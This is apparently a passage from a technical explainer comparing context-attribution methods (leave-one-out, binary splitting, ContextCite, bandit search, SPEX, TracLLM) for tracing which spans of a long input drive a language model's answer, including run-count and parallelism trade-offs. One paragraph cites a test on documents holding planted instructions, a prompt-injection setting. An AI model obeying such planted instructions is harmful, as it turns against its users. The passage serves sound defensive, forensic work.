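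This avoids the need for output probabilities, which many closed services don't provide, but the scores describe the smaller model. Chlenski and colleagues found that removing a sentence can affect two models quite differently. A few masked runs on the closed model would show whether the top-ranked spans matter there too.

AttriBoT, Liu and colleagues' faster leave-one-out method, also uses a smaller model. Its three techniques combine well because each saves computation in a different way, but it still approximates leave-one-out, so it misses redundant causes.

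### Random masking compared with halving

For a file of 200 spans, the methods compare as follows. The run counts for ContextCite and bandit search are those their developers tested, and the others follow from n.

| Method | Runs | All runs at once? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 200 | Yes | Score for each span |
| Repeated binary splitting, five responsible spans | At most 46 | No | One set |
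| ContextCite | 32–256 | Yes | Score for each span |
| Bandit search | 20–100 | No | Score for each span |
| ProxySPEX | 3,100–12,200 | Yes | Scores for spans and combinations |
| SPEX | 1,968–31,488 | Yes | Scores for spans and combinations |

If a run takes ten seconds and the service accepts 64 requests at a time, ContextCite can finish 64 runs in ten seconds. Binary splitting could take almost eight minutes for its 46 tests, because each depends on the one before. Halving makes more sense when the investigator pays by the run and can wait. Bandit search also uses earlier results to choose later runs, so it can't run them all in parallel. Pan and colleagues measured 34 seconds for 100 runs of their method and 37 for SHAP, but SHAP's masks don't depend on earlier results, so its runs could all be sent at once.

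Random masking works much better than ddmin when answers vary between runs. In ddmin, one false 1 can make the search discard the cause, so each test may need several runs. With 64 random masks, one wrong result changes the average for any span by only about 1/32, and no span is ever eliminated. The investigator can therefore use every run to test a new mask instead of repeating old ones.

However, ddmin needs only a yes or no from each test. ContextCite and bandit search use the probability of the original answer, and Pan and colleagues leave open how to handle services that return only text. An investigator could fit the linear model to yes-or-no results or to one of MExGen's similarity scores, but fitting it to yes-or-no results would take more runs because each result contains less information than a probability.

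A ranking covers every span, and the same runs can explain several statements in one answer, because the model can return a probability for each statement. But a ranking doesn't provide a cutoff for relevance. If the memo scores 0.75 and the next three paragraphs score 0.25, 0.25 and 0.2, the scores don't show that the paragraph at 0.2 is irrelevant. A 1-minimal set has no such doubtful members, though it may leave out a second cause.

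Cohen-Wang, Kang, Butler, Pan and their colleagues compared their methods only with other ways of scoring spans, not with ddmin. The closest to a direct comparison is Wang and colleagues' test on MuSiQue, where TracLLM was clearly more precise than ContextCite and took about the same time. TracLLM doesn't rely on halving alone, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of halving. The result is consistent with the arithmetic above, because each document held five planted instructions, and with five copies each span has a weight of only 1/16.

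The employer could also use the two approaches in sequence. They could run 64 random masks in parallel, take the ten highest-ranked paragraphs and check that these produce the error with everything else masked. Running ddmin on those ten would then remove any that ranked high by chance. If the error persists when only those ten are masked, the other 190 paragraphs also contain a cause, and the employer can run a new series of masks on them.
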